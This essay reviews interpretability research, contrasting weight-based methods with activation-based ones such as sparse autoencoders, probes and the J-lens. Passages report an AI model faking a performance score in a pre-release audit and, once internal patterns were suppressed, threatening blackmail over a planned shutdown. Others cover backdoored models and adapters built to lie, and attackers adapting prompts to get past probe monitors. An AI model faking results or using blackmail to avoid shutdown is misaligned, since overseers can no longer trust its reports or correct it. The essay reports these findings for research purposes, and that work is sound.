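
Four of the networks played Atari games, taking the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead of a grid. Claude named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, including every attempt on Pong and Freeway but none on Ms. Pac-Man. It was good at finding which bytes had large weights, but it relied on published maps of the games' memory, remembered from training, to work out what the bytes meant in Pong and Breakout. It had no matching map for Ms. Pac-Man.

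In another test, Kundu added unused inputs and outputs to four control networks so that their shape would not reveal the task. The new shape, eight inputs and four outputs, happened to match that of a well-known task called LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When the networks were given a different shape, Claude named another task with that shape in 21 of 28 attempts. It was right in the other seven, which were the only ones where it mentioned unused inputs.

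When examining the language models, Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, including ten on models that had learned from Python or Japanese. It had estimated from the weights that the Python model used about 75 to 100 characters, far more than the 26 to 38 it estimated for the others, but it explained the difference away. In all 15 attempts, it also found the head that copies earlier text. It did this by multiplying weight matrices as Elhage and colleagues do, although the prompt didn't suggest this method. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher, thinks such abilities probably emerged because the models had trained on earlier human experiments of this kind, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*.

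*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* distinguishes what Claude reads in a network's weights from what it remembers about the dataset. The paper gave Claude the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Claude found this split in the last layer's weights and named the dataset. The paper then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still grouped those four outputs together but named them according to the standard order, so it labelled output 2 a bird when it was an aeroplane.

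Claude also mistook a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images for a classifier of animal photographs, and took a feature that responds most to trees as evidence for "frog". Even with shuffled weights, its best guess was CIFAR-10, at 45% confidence. Some of its local calculations were excellent, such as working out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. The paper describes this kind of weight reading as local arithmetic plus dataset priors, which seems right for Claude, though most of the tests were single runs. The paper did not test Astra, which had identified the training language correctly every time in the MIT study.

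### Finding a poisoned model

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could find hidden behaviour in weights. They gave it pairs of language models with 190 million weights each and told it that one model in each pair was poisoned. The poisoned model writes gibberish whenever its input contains a certain keyword. Astra could read the files but not run any code. They also tested Astra on adapters for the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B.

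| What Astra had to pick out | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two settings |

Guessing would be right half the time, so only the first and third results are good evidence of an ability. Astra never found a trigger or described what the poisoned or malicious models did.

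Astra's reasons for its ten correct answers show how it could succeed without understanding the attack. A few special tokens that rarely occur in normal text had trained embeddings in the poisoned model but still looked untrained in the clean one. Astra took these tokens for the trigger. Goworek and colleagues think they came from the gibberish responses, which contained tokens from the whole vocabulary. A poisoned model that answered in ordinary words might not have left this clue. The adapters that Goel and colleagues trained also failed to find triggers.

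### The edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B

The MIT study's most widely discussed result was an improvement to Qwen3.5-0.8B. In its "thinking" mode, this model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, and it scored 7.9%. After Astra changed 131,072 of its weights (0.016%), 33.1% of its answers reached the limit and its score rose to 48.1%.

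Astra had Python and up to 50 batches of practice problems to run the model on. It found a direction associated with looping and subtracted multiples of it from 64 columns of the MLP output matrix in each of two layers. If d is the direction and a lists how much to subtract from each column, the edit is

W′ = W − daᵀ

and for neuron activations h, the layer now writes

W′h = Wh − (a·h)d

This is a rank-one change, like an edit by ROME. It pushes the residual stream away from d by an amount that depends on the current activations. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as activation steering, an established technique for changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. The paper also reports that Astra's prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem, and that Astra built d from short made-up texts with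 and without repetition. The most famous result about editing weights therefore relied heavily on activations.

Other edits fix the same fault. In Kundu's version of the experiment, which used the same model and tests, Claude edited the output end of the model. It reduced all the token scores, lowered the score of "Wait", which the model kept using to restart its reasoning, and raised the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. Reducing all the scores is partly equivalent to raising the sampling temperature, the number that scores are divided by before the model picks a token at random. For example, multiplying the scores by 0.6 at a temperature of 0.6 gives the same probabilities as a temperature of 1. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used ordinary gradient training on a small selection of weights, which took between two and nine minutes.

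| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.7–7.9% |
| Astra: subtract the looping direction | 131,072 | 48.1% |
| Syed: gradient training | Up to 139,750 | About 46% |
| Claude: all three changes to the scores | 6,144 | 58.1% |
| Claude: reduce all the scores only | 1,024 | 20.9% |

Astra's edit scored 52.1% when Syed tested it, and combining it with a weaker version of the gradient edit gave 62.2%. Because edits in such different places worked, the success of any one edit is poor evidence that it was made where the looping starts, as with the factual edits that Hase and colleagues studied.

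The edits also seem to have removed an obstacle without making the model better at mathematics. In Kundu's test, every answer that the original model finished was correct. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scores 44 to 52% with its thinking mode off, the default setting. Neither Astra nor Claude could improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. On a broader set of 42 tasks, *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found that AI agents can read small networks but cannot yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

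### Which model is sycophantic?

Takehi and colleagues also compared weights and activations directly. They gave Astra two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M and asked which was sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with the user. Using only the weights and Python, Astra failed in all four attempts. It could then see attention patterns, but not answers, on up to 16 texts of its own, and picked the right model in all three pairs it was given.

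This looks like a clear win for activations, but Claude succeeded from the weights when Kundu repeated the test.

| | Takehi and colleagues | Kundu |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Correct from weights | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
| Correct with attention patterns | 3 of 3 pairs | 6 of 6 attempts |
| Embedding and vocabulary supplied | Not stated | Yes |

Claude's method depended on the embedding and vocabulary. For each attention head, it used the output-value circuit to calculate how strongly the head copied answer labels (A to D and 1 to 4) compared with random tokens. Some later-layer heads copied labels far more strongly in one model than in the other, and Claude chose the model with the stronger copying as the sycophant. Without the embedding, Claude could not have known which directions stood for labels. Kundu doesn't know whether Astra had this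 information. One of Astra's answers mentioned changes to "number-oriented" output weights, which suggests that it had at least the output layer.

The models Kundu trained may also have been easier to tell apart. In each pair, both versions trained on the same questions in the same order, along with an answer suggested by the user. One learned to give the suggested answer, which was often a single letter or digit, and the other was supposed to learn the correct one. But the "honest" versions chose the correct option only 23 to 29% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Claude therefore had to distinguish a model that copies the user from one that doesn't, and single-token copying is the behavior that is easiest to see in an output-value circuit.

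The samples are also small. Claude made two attempts on each of three pairs and named the same head both times, so the six successes are closer to three independent ones, which guessing would produce one time in eight. Guessing would also produce four wrong answers in a row one time in 16. Giving Astra the models that Kundu trained, with and without the embedding, would be a much better test than comparing 0 of 4 with 6 of 6.

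In Kundu's test, attention patterns still led Claude to a more specific and better-supported explanation than the weights did. Its average confidence rose from 72% to 87%, and it named heads in layers 11 and 12. On 200 new prompts, these heads ranked first or second out of 72 by how much more they attended to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. The heads Claude had named from the weights, in layers 16 and 17, ranked tenth or eleventh and failed the check Kundu had set in advance. That check was not entirely fair to them, since it measures where a head attends and Claude's claim was about what the head copies. The earlier heads may find the suggestion and the later ones may help repeat it, but Kundu did not ablate the later heads to test this.

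## How much activation-based work is there, and what has it achieved?

Nobody appears to have published a count of interpretability papers by method, so any estimate of the imbalance has to combine narrower figures. The most useful one covers SAEs. For *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and an archive of language-processing papers for work published up to 12 October 2026. They found 194 candidates and kept 138 studies of SAEs in language models.

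| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE studies | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 |

The yearly totals are sums of the survey's separate counts for eight topics. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that these figures do not form a growth curve, partly because a paper that first appeared in 2024 and reached a conference in 2025 counts under 2025. The survey leaves out most SAE work on images and all activation-based work that does not use SAEs.

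A hand-made list of the main papers on parameter decomposition has eight entries. The four from 2025 are APD, L3D, SPD, and Christensen and Smith's work on small transformers. The four from 2026 are the VPD study by Braun and colleagues, targeted decomposition, Sparse Weight Decomposition, and the read and write features of Cao and colleagues. That compares with 119 SAE studies from the same two years, or about 15 for each parameter decomposition paper. The list will miss some papers, but if it missed half of them, the ratio would still be about seven to one. Adding fact editing, task vectors and weight space learning would make the weight-based total much larger, and adding probes and steering would do the same for activations.

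Keyword searches are an unreliable way to count papers in this field. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" on 17 April 2025 and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. The term is meant to cover every method, yet the 2024 total is only five more than the 18 SAE studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues list for that year. The search evidently missed much of the field, and comparing searches for "sparse autoencoder" and "parameter decomposition" would have the same weakness.

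The space a general survey gives to each approach is another rough guide. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, from November 2026, has about nine pages on SAEs and less than one on weight-sparse training. Its table of contents has no heading for parameter decomposition.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

SAEs build on sparse coding, which researchers had developed over decades for other purposes. In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. at Anthropic separately applied it to transformers. The Anthropic team studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal text and Hebrew. The team could not see many of these features by looking at single neurons.

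In May 2024, Templeton and co-workers at Anthropic did the same for one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Their largest SAE had 34 million latents. About 65% of them never activated in a large sample of text, leaving about 12 million in use. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held it at a high value, the model kept bringing up the bridge in its answers. agarriga recalls in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that Anthropic briefly let the public try this version.

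The demonstration showed that a feature found without labels could control a large model's behaviour, but not that the dictionary was complete. According to agarriga, SAEs still explain only about 80% of the variance in activations.

Most researchers cannot afford to train SAEs on this scale, so public collections are important. The best known is Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024. It contains more than 400 SAEs and covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Training them took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. Anyone can browse their latents on the website Neuronpedia. A similar collection for Qwen models, Qwen-Scope, followed in 2026.

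### Tracing one answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to single prompts. Among other things, they traced how the model plans rhymes and handles several languages, as *J-Space* (2026) recounts.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The researchers made a graph for it in four steps:

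1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the model's MLP layers. Putting it in place of those layers gives a replacement model.
2. They ran the original model on the prompt and copied its attention patterns into the replacement model. They also added back everything the transcoder had got wrong, as "error nodes", so that the replacement gave exactly the same output on this prompt.
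3. With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. They calculated each contribution and drew it as an edge in the graph.
4. They removed the weakest nodes and edges, and grouped related features by hand.

As an invented example of the third step, suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4, through a connection with a weight of 0.5. The "Texas" feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2, a "capital" feature contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the error nodes contribute 0.4. The total is 3.3, and the error nodes' share, about 12%, is unexplained.

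In the real graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A weaker path also led directly from Dallas to Austin. To test this account, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model works out the state as an intermediate step, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and nothing else had changed.

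The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these leave out part of the computation. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to particular words, because the method copies the attention patterns instead of deriving them.

### Concepts that a model does not write down

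Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes a simpler tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For every word in the vocabulary, the J-lens finds the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are strongest at any moment. Anthropic calls the whole collection of patterns the J-space.

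The words on the list often appear nowhere in the text. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through the model. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers also replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China" on four prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the correct ones for China, so several computations seem to use the same pattern.

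A successful swap does not always identify the mechanism that a model normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and co-workers, in which an edit changed the answer through a route that was inactive before the edit. Anthropic also deleted the strongest J-space patterns without replacing them, which is better evidence of what the model normally uses. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

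The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and holds only a few dozen concepts at a time. Studying it can therefore help explain one important part of the computation, but the rest requires other methods. Some of the results also hold outside Anthropic's own models. Nanda, who wrote one of the outside commentaries, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

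The most practical results concern safety tests. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score in one scenario and instead edited the file containing the score. As it typed the false numbers, the lens showed "manipulation". In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour alone would therefore have given an evaluator too much reassurance.

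These are selected cases, and Anthropic does not report how often the lens misses a hidden intention or indicates one that isn't there. An auditor would need both rates to rely on the lens.

### Simple probes and SAEs

A linear probe is a much older and simpler way to use activations. It multiplies an activation vector x by a learned vector w and adds a constant b:

score = w·x + b

Researchers train w and b on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, so that harmful ones get higher scores. An SAE is trained without labels, but its latents can also serve as inputs to a classifier.

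In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two on Gemma 2 9B. The task was to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, even if the request was disguised. The 4,046 training prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. A further 3,850 prompts came from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training prompts.

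SAEs did poorly on the unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had expected them to do best. They had reasoned that a classifier that uses only a few clear concepts would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

| Classifier | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | Perfect | Nearly perfect (0.999) |
| Best single SAE latent | Could not fit the training data | Much worse than the linear probe |
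| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

The score of 0.999 is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

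The linear probe scored 0.999, so SAEs could only tie or lose on this task. Smith and colleagues did not treat the result as decisive and gave more weight to similar results from other groups. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared classifiers across many datasets, including settings with little data or faulty labels. In every setting, SAE classifiers did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression. They sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard classifiers gave no consistent improvement.

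### Steering with SAE features

SAEs have also performed poorly at activation steering. In 2025, Wu and co-workers created AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. A language model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the intended concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. If any rating is 0, so is the overall score, which means a method gets no credit for inserting the concept into nonsense. SAEs did worse than several simple methods, and writing the concept into the prompt worked best.

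In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark underrated SAEs because the latents had poor labels. They relabelled latents using tags that people had attached to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites. The relabelled latents performed nearly as well as LoRA fine-tuning but still worse than prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results improve the case for SAEs, but their comparison differed from Wu and co-workers' in two ways. They chose the steering strength separately for each latent, while Wu and co-workers used one strength for all of them. They also used labels from people, and an SAE's main advantage was supposed to be that it didn't need such labels.

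Another benchmark, by Gurgurov and co-workers, tested methods for controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B answers in. Adding the difference between two languages' average activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation on SAE latents scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

### Monitoring deployed models

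Probes are the activation-based method most used in practice. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. They add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. The best probes were about as accurate as a separate language model that reads each request, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

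That result took more than training a linear probe, because the standard designs failed on long inputs. A common design averages all the token scores. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt if the average is above zero. The probe then misses any prompt with 100 or more other tokens.

| Prompt length | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
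| 40 tokens | 2 | 5 |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.99 | 5 |

A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt detects the short prompt but misses the long one, so Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or the highest average over a short stretch of text.

They also combined probes with a language model. The probe classifies a request alone when its score is very low or very high, and the language model classifies the uncertain cases. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone while using the language model on only 8% of requests, although the margin of error was wide. However, the new probes did little to stop attackers who kept adjusting their prompts until one got through. A probe also does not explain how the model recognises a cyberattack, or what the model does with that information.

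SAEs have had some practical use. Goodfire announced in October 2025 that it had deployed SAE-based probes with Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, to detect personal information in text.

### Have researchers given up on SAEs?

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind once aimed mainly to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. After the 2025 experiments, the team made SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and that researchers had probably invested too much in them. The team planned instead to study how fine-tuning changes models, what happens inside models trained to deceive, and how models reason in writing.

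According to agarriga, this announcement was the turning point in opinion about SAEs. Lee Sharkey's group, which went on to develop parameter decomposition, had already stopped using SAEs because of doubts about how transformers represent concepts.

Researchers' opinions seem to have changed more than their output. Lamsiyah and colleagues list more SAE studies from the first nine months or so of 2026 than from all of 2025, although publication delays may explain some of this. Interest in the wider field also remains high. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that over 600 people attended a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They planned the next one around a debate between "pragmatic" researchers, who judge methods by their usefulness on practical tasks, and "ambitious" ones, who still aim to explain fully how models work.

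The best defence of SAEs is that most of these comparisons test them on the wrong task. In each case, someone had already chosen the concept, such as harmful intent or the French language, and could collect examples of it, which gives an advantage to methods trained on those examples. Peng and co-workers argued in 2025 that researchers should use SAEs to discover concepts they did not know to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a probe for a known target, and using an SAE when a large, reusable list of features would help with exploration.

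Early in Google DeepMind's own experiment, for example, one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have separated the two groups using punctuation. The researchers corrected this and similar flaws before comparing SAEs with linear probes. The linear probes performed better, but SAEs had helped them by exposing the question-mark flaw.

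*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods can reveal such flaws too. For example, a researcher can run a linear probe over ordinary text and read the highest-scoring passages. But training the probe requires a labelled dataset, so this approach doesn't fully replace a method that works without labels.

Agarriga thinks giving up on SAEs would be an overreaction, and hopes a better theory of how models represent concepts will improve them. That hope is reasonable, but so far the evidence that SAEs help researchers discover new concepts consists mostly of individual examples. Nobody has shown how many important concepts an SAE finds that a careful researcher with simpler tools would miss.

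The table compares these methods with the weight-based ones. The developers of Gemini and Claude do not publish the models' sizes.

| Approach | Largest well-documented model | Practical uses | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activations** | | | |
| Probes | Gemini | Monitoring for misuse | Attackers who adapt can get past them |
| SAEs | Claude 3 Sonnet | Finding flaws in datasets, detecting personal data | Latents may not match the model's own features |
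| Circuit tracing | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Explaining single answers | Gives insight on about a quarter of prompts |
| J-lens | Claude Opus 4.6 | Finding unstated concepts in safety tests | Covers a small part of the model's activity |
| **Weights** | | | |
| Reading weight matrices | Gemma 2 9B | Describing neurons and features | Interference, and behaviour that depends on context |
| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | None yet | Needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation |
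| Parameter decomposition | 67 million weights in full, one matrix of a 27-billion-weight model | Experimental edits | Damaging masks break it, and repeated runs disagree |
| Weight differences | Llama 3.3 70B | Experimental audits for backdoors and hidden behaviour | Reveal what a model learned, but not how it works |
| AI models that read weights | 190 million weights | None yet | Often guess from familiar examples |

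## Why has activation-based work attracted more attention?

No survey seems to have asked interpretability researchers why they chose their methods, so the evidence about causes is indirect. It comes from technical measurements, remarks by a handful of prominent researchers, and inferences from how the methods work. Researchers can explain their own choices with some authority, but their views on what motivated several hundred colleagues deserve less weight.

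Researchers were studying weights before the surge of SAE papers began in 2024. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) mentions a 1986 paper in which Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers studied the first-layer weights of a network, and Olah's group was reading the weights of InceptionV1 in 2020. A cause that applied just as much in 1986 therefore can't by itself explain the surge.

### Are there too many weights?

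Weights vastly outnumber activations. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026, the residual stream has 768 numbers at each position in a text. The attention and MLP matrices contain about 28 million weights, more than 36,000 times as many. The ratio gets worse in larger models. If the stream has d numbers, each layer of a standard transformer has four attention matrices with d² weights each and two MLP matrices with 4d² each. For L layers, the number of weights per number in the stream is

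L(4d² + 8d²) / d = 12Ld

A model with 100 layers and a stream of 10,000 numbers would have 12 million weights for each number in the stream.

These figures come from measurement and arithmetic, but only researchers can say whether size put them off studying weights. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, which accompanied the 2026 study, describes weights as enormous, inscrutable matrices and says this is why the field has focused mainly on activations. But Goodfire chose to study weights, so this is a claim about other people's motives.

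The ratio also compares a whole model with a single activation vector. The resources a method needs depend more on the size of the units it has to learn. The table gives these sizes for the same four-layer model, ignoring biases.

| Unit | Numbers in one unit | Numbers in 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent for the residual stream | 1,536 | 15 million |
| Rank-one piece of an attention matrix | 1,536 | 15 million |
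| Rank-one piece of an MLP matrix | 3,840 | 38 million |
| Component in the first version of parameter decomposition | 28 million | 280 billion |

The first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), was hard to apply to large networks because each component needed as much memory as the whole network. Sharkey said in episode 41 of a podcast on AI safety research (Filan, 2025) that his group had wanted a theoretically satisfying method first and had left efficiency for later.

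Rank-one pieces, introduced in June 2025, removed most of the memory problem. Goodfire thought the new method might be competitive with SAEs in computation. This now looks optimistic, since the later decomposition of the four-layer model took more computation than training the model did. Memory and computation requirements therefore help explain why parameter decomposition started with toy networks, but not why few people used weight-based methods that need less computation, such as multiplying an attention head's matrices together, which requires no training.

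### One network has only one set of weights

SAEs learn from huge numbers of examples. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) recommended about 200,000 training steps with up to 4,096 activation vectors each, or up to about 819 million in total. All of these vectors can come from one model, which has only one set of weights.

The number of examples matters because we can infer little from a single vector about the directions that produced it. Suppose we record the activation vectors (2, 0), (0, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 1). Each lies along one of two lines, so a dictionary containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) can describe each vector with one entry. But if we had only (3, 1), we couldn't tell whether it was (3, 0) + (0, 1), (2, 0) + (1, 1), or a direction of its own. Weights are ambiguous in the same way, and Sharkey acknowledges that infinitely many sets of components add up to the weights of any network.

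This is why nobody can simply train an ordinary SAE on one network's weights. Parameter decomposition gets around the problem by running the network on many texts, each of which provides evidence about which pieces of the weights matter. Local Loss Landscape Decomposition similarly gets a new gradient from every input. Researchers who train models to read weights instead collect thousands of networks.

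We can only infer that the small number of examples was a cause, and some evidence suggests that priorities mattered more. In the same 2024 updates, Anthropic researchers pointed out that SAEs ignore weights and gradients, and that using them should make training much more efficient. They proposed an extra penalty that would encourage only a few features to influence the model's predictions on any input. In a brief test on a one-layer transformer, the resulting features seemed about as good as ordinary ones. They planned to return to the idea, but perhaps not for several months.

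### Do researchers need to understand activations first?

In 2022, Olah argued that a weight only makes sense if we understand the activations it connects. He concluded that finding interpretable neurons or features was arguably the field's central task. On this plan, studying activations is a step towards understanding weights, because once researchers have found these neurons or features, they can understand each weight separately, as a link between two features.

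Olah's essay is unusually good evidence about researchers' motives because it describes his own research programme. He wrote it before SAEs became popular, so he wasn't justifying their success after the fact. His team at Anthropic later published some of the most influential SAE research.

Interference weights then made it hard for the team to move on to studying the weights as planned, so it traced circuits one prompt at a time instead. The number of connections was another difficulty. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) report training transcoders with tens of millions of features and worry that they will eventually need billions. Even 10 million features have 100 trillion possible pairs.

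Filan suggested another reason activations are easier to study. In a toy network that compresses a list of inputs and then recovers them, researchers know what the network has to represent. It is much harder to say in advance how a network should divide up its computation, so there is less to test a weight-based method against. Sharkey questioned this at first but then agreed that it was fair. His group had built a network by hand to know its mechanisms, but its gradients were so poorly behaved that APD worked poorly on it, and the group put the experiment in an appendix.

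Sharkey disagrees with Olah about whether computations or representations should come first. He thinks computations are more fundamental, and that a feature is best defined as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. In his example, the SAE directions for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen would be similar. An SAE can reveal this pattern without explaining it. Sharkey's explanation is that the network has to apply the same "German" computation to all three. But he told Filan that this might only postpone the problem, because the computations could turn out to have unexplained patterns too.

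Sharkey also had a more practical reason for leaving SAEs. While working on attention with several junior researchers, he found that each difficulty seemed to require another SAE or transcoder. He wanted a single method that would work on any architecture.

Even so, Sharkey's group works out what its subcomponents do by looking at the texts on which they matter. Researchers have good reason to run the model because they need meaningful inputs, but they can still decompose its weights instead of its activations.

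### Monitoring and steering

Activations are more useful than weights for some purposes. The weights are the same whether a user asks for a recipe or a bioweapon, so someone examining only the weights can't tell which request the model is processing. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes". He suggested using a probe on the activations, which takes little compute, to pick out the most suspicious 1% of a model's activity, and running a more compute-intensive monitor only on that. This would reduce the compute needed for monitoring by a factor of about 100.

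Nanda also cares more about understanding models than controlling them. He compares understanding to an X-ray and control to a cast. Researchers already have many ways to change a model's behaviour, but few ways to find out what is happening inside it. If a probe detects that someone is using a model to make bioweapons, he would rather switch the model off than try to subtract the bioweapons direction from its activations.

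Google's use of probes in Gemini shows that this advantage is real. But it doesn't explain the surge in SAE research well, because the surge began before Google described these probes in 2026. SAEs had also done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. Smith and colleagues write that the large investment in SAEs made most sense when people hoped they would transform the rest of interpretability. The surge may therefore have owed more to hopes for future uses than to existing uses.

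Weight-based methods could also be useful, including for auditing fine-tuned models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a podcast interview with Sharkey, suggests that parameter decomposition could make it easier to remove unwanted abilities, because researchers could directly change the weights responsible.

### Did SAEs have a head start?

Anthropic published its SAE study of a one-layer model in October 2023 and its study of Claude 3 Sonnet seven months later. Braun and colleagues published the first toy results for parameter decomposition in January 2025, and the decomposition of a 67-million-weight language model followed sixteen months later.

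This comparison exaggerates how much faster SAEs developed, because it counts SAEs from their use on a trained language model but parameter decomposition from its use on toy networks. Sharkey and co-workers were already using SAEs for interpretability in 2022. If we count from late 2022, SAEs took about a year and a half to reach Claude 3 Sonnet, similar to the sixteen months for parameter decomposition. The two methods differ far more in the size of the models they reached than in how quickly they developed.

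Research on SAEs could grow quickly because it adapted an existing technique, sparse coding. SAEs were also fairly predictable to train. By April 2024, Anthropic could train SAEs with millions of features, and the loss fell consistently as the number of features increased, so a laboratory with a lot of computing power had an obvious way to use it. APD, by contrast, needed careful tuning even on toy networks. In June 2025, Sharkey said APD's two main problems were robustness and scale, and guessed that a scalable method was between three months and three years away.

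These dates are well documented, but the claim that the head start attracted researchers is an inference. It is supported by Nanda's remark to 80,000 Hours that people tend to choose projects where they expect to make progress, especially in a young field where most attempts fail.

SAEs offered many such projects. According to Sharkey, researchers could make a recognised contribution by showing that SAE latents in a model were interpretable. The method's faults also created work. For example, SAEs tend to underestimate how active their latents should be, and a series of papers proposed solutions to this problem alone.

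### Tools, mentors and money

Much activation-based research takes few resources to start. One exercise for beginners is to generate 32 happy texts and 32 sad ones, calculate the difference between a small model's average activations on the two sets, and add it to the activations while the model writes. Nanda says mechanistic interpretability is easy to enter without much computing power. Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia also let people use SAEs without training them.

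Free SAEs probably helped the method spread, though no one seems to have measured how many projects would not have happened without them. Low cost alone is a weaker explanation, because anyone can also download GPT-2 small and apply singular value decomposition to its weight matrices on a laptop. The SAEs also come with a website of labelled features, which such weight-based projects lack.

Mentoring may have had a larger effect. agarriga attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Nanda's charisma and the many enthusiastic young people he was mentoring. This is one person's opinion, but it is plausible because the field is small and beginners often take up their mentor's topic. Mentoring can help weight-based research in the same way. The 2026 decomposition study has eight authors, three of whom list MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, as their affiliation.

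The field was also concentrated in a few organisations. In April 2024, just as SAE research was taking off, Anthropic estimated that there were about 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on its own team. Not everyone on that team worked on SAEs, but with about a third of the field's full-time jobs at Anthropic, the company's choice of method must have influenced the whole field. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, put the field at hundreds of people in 2025, so Anthropic's influence has probably declined since.

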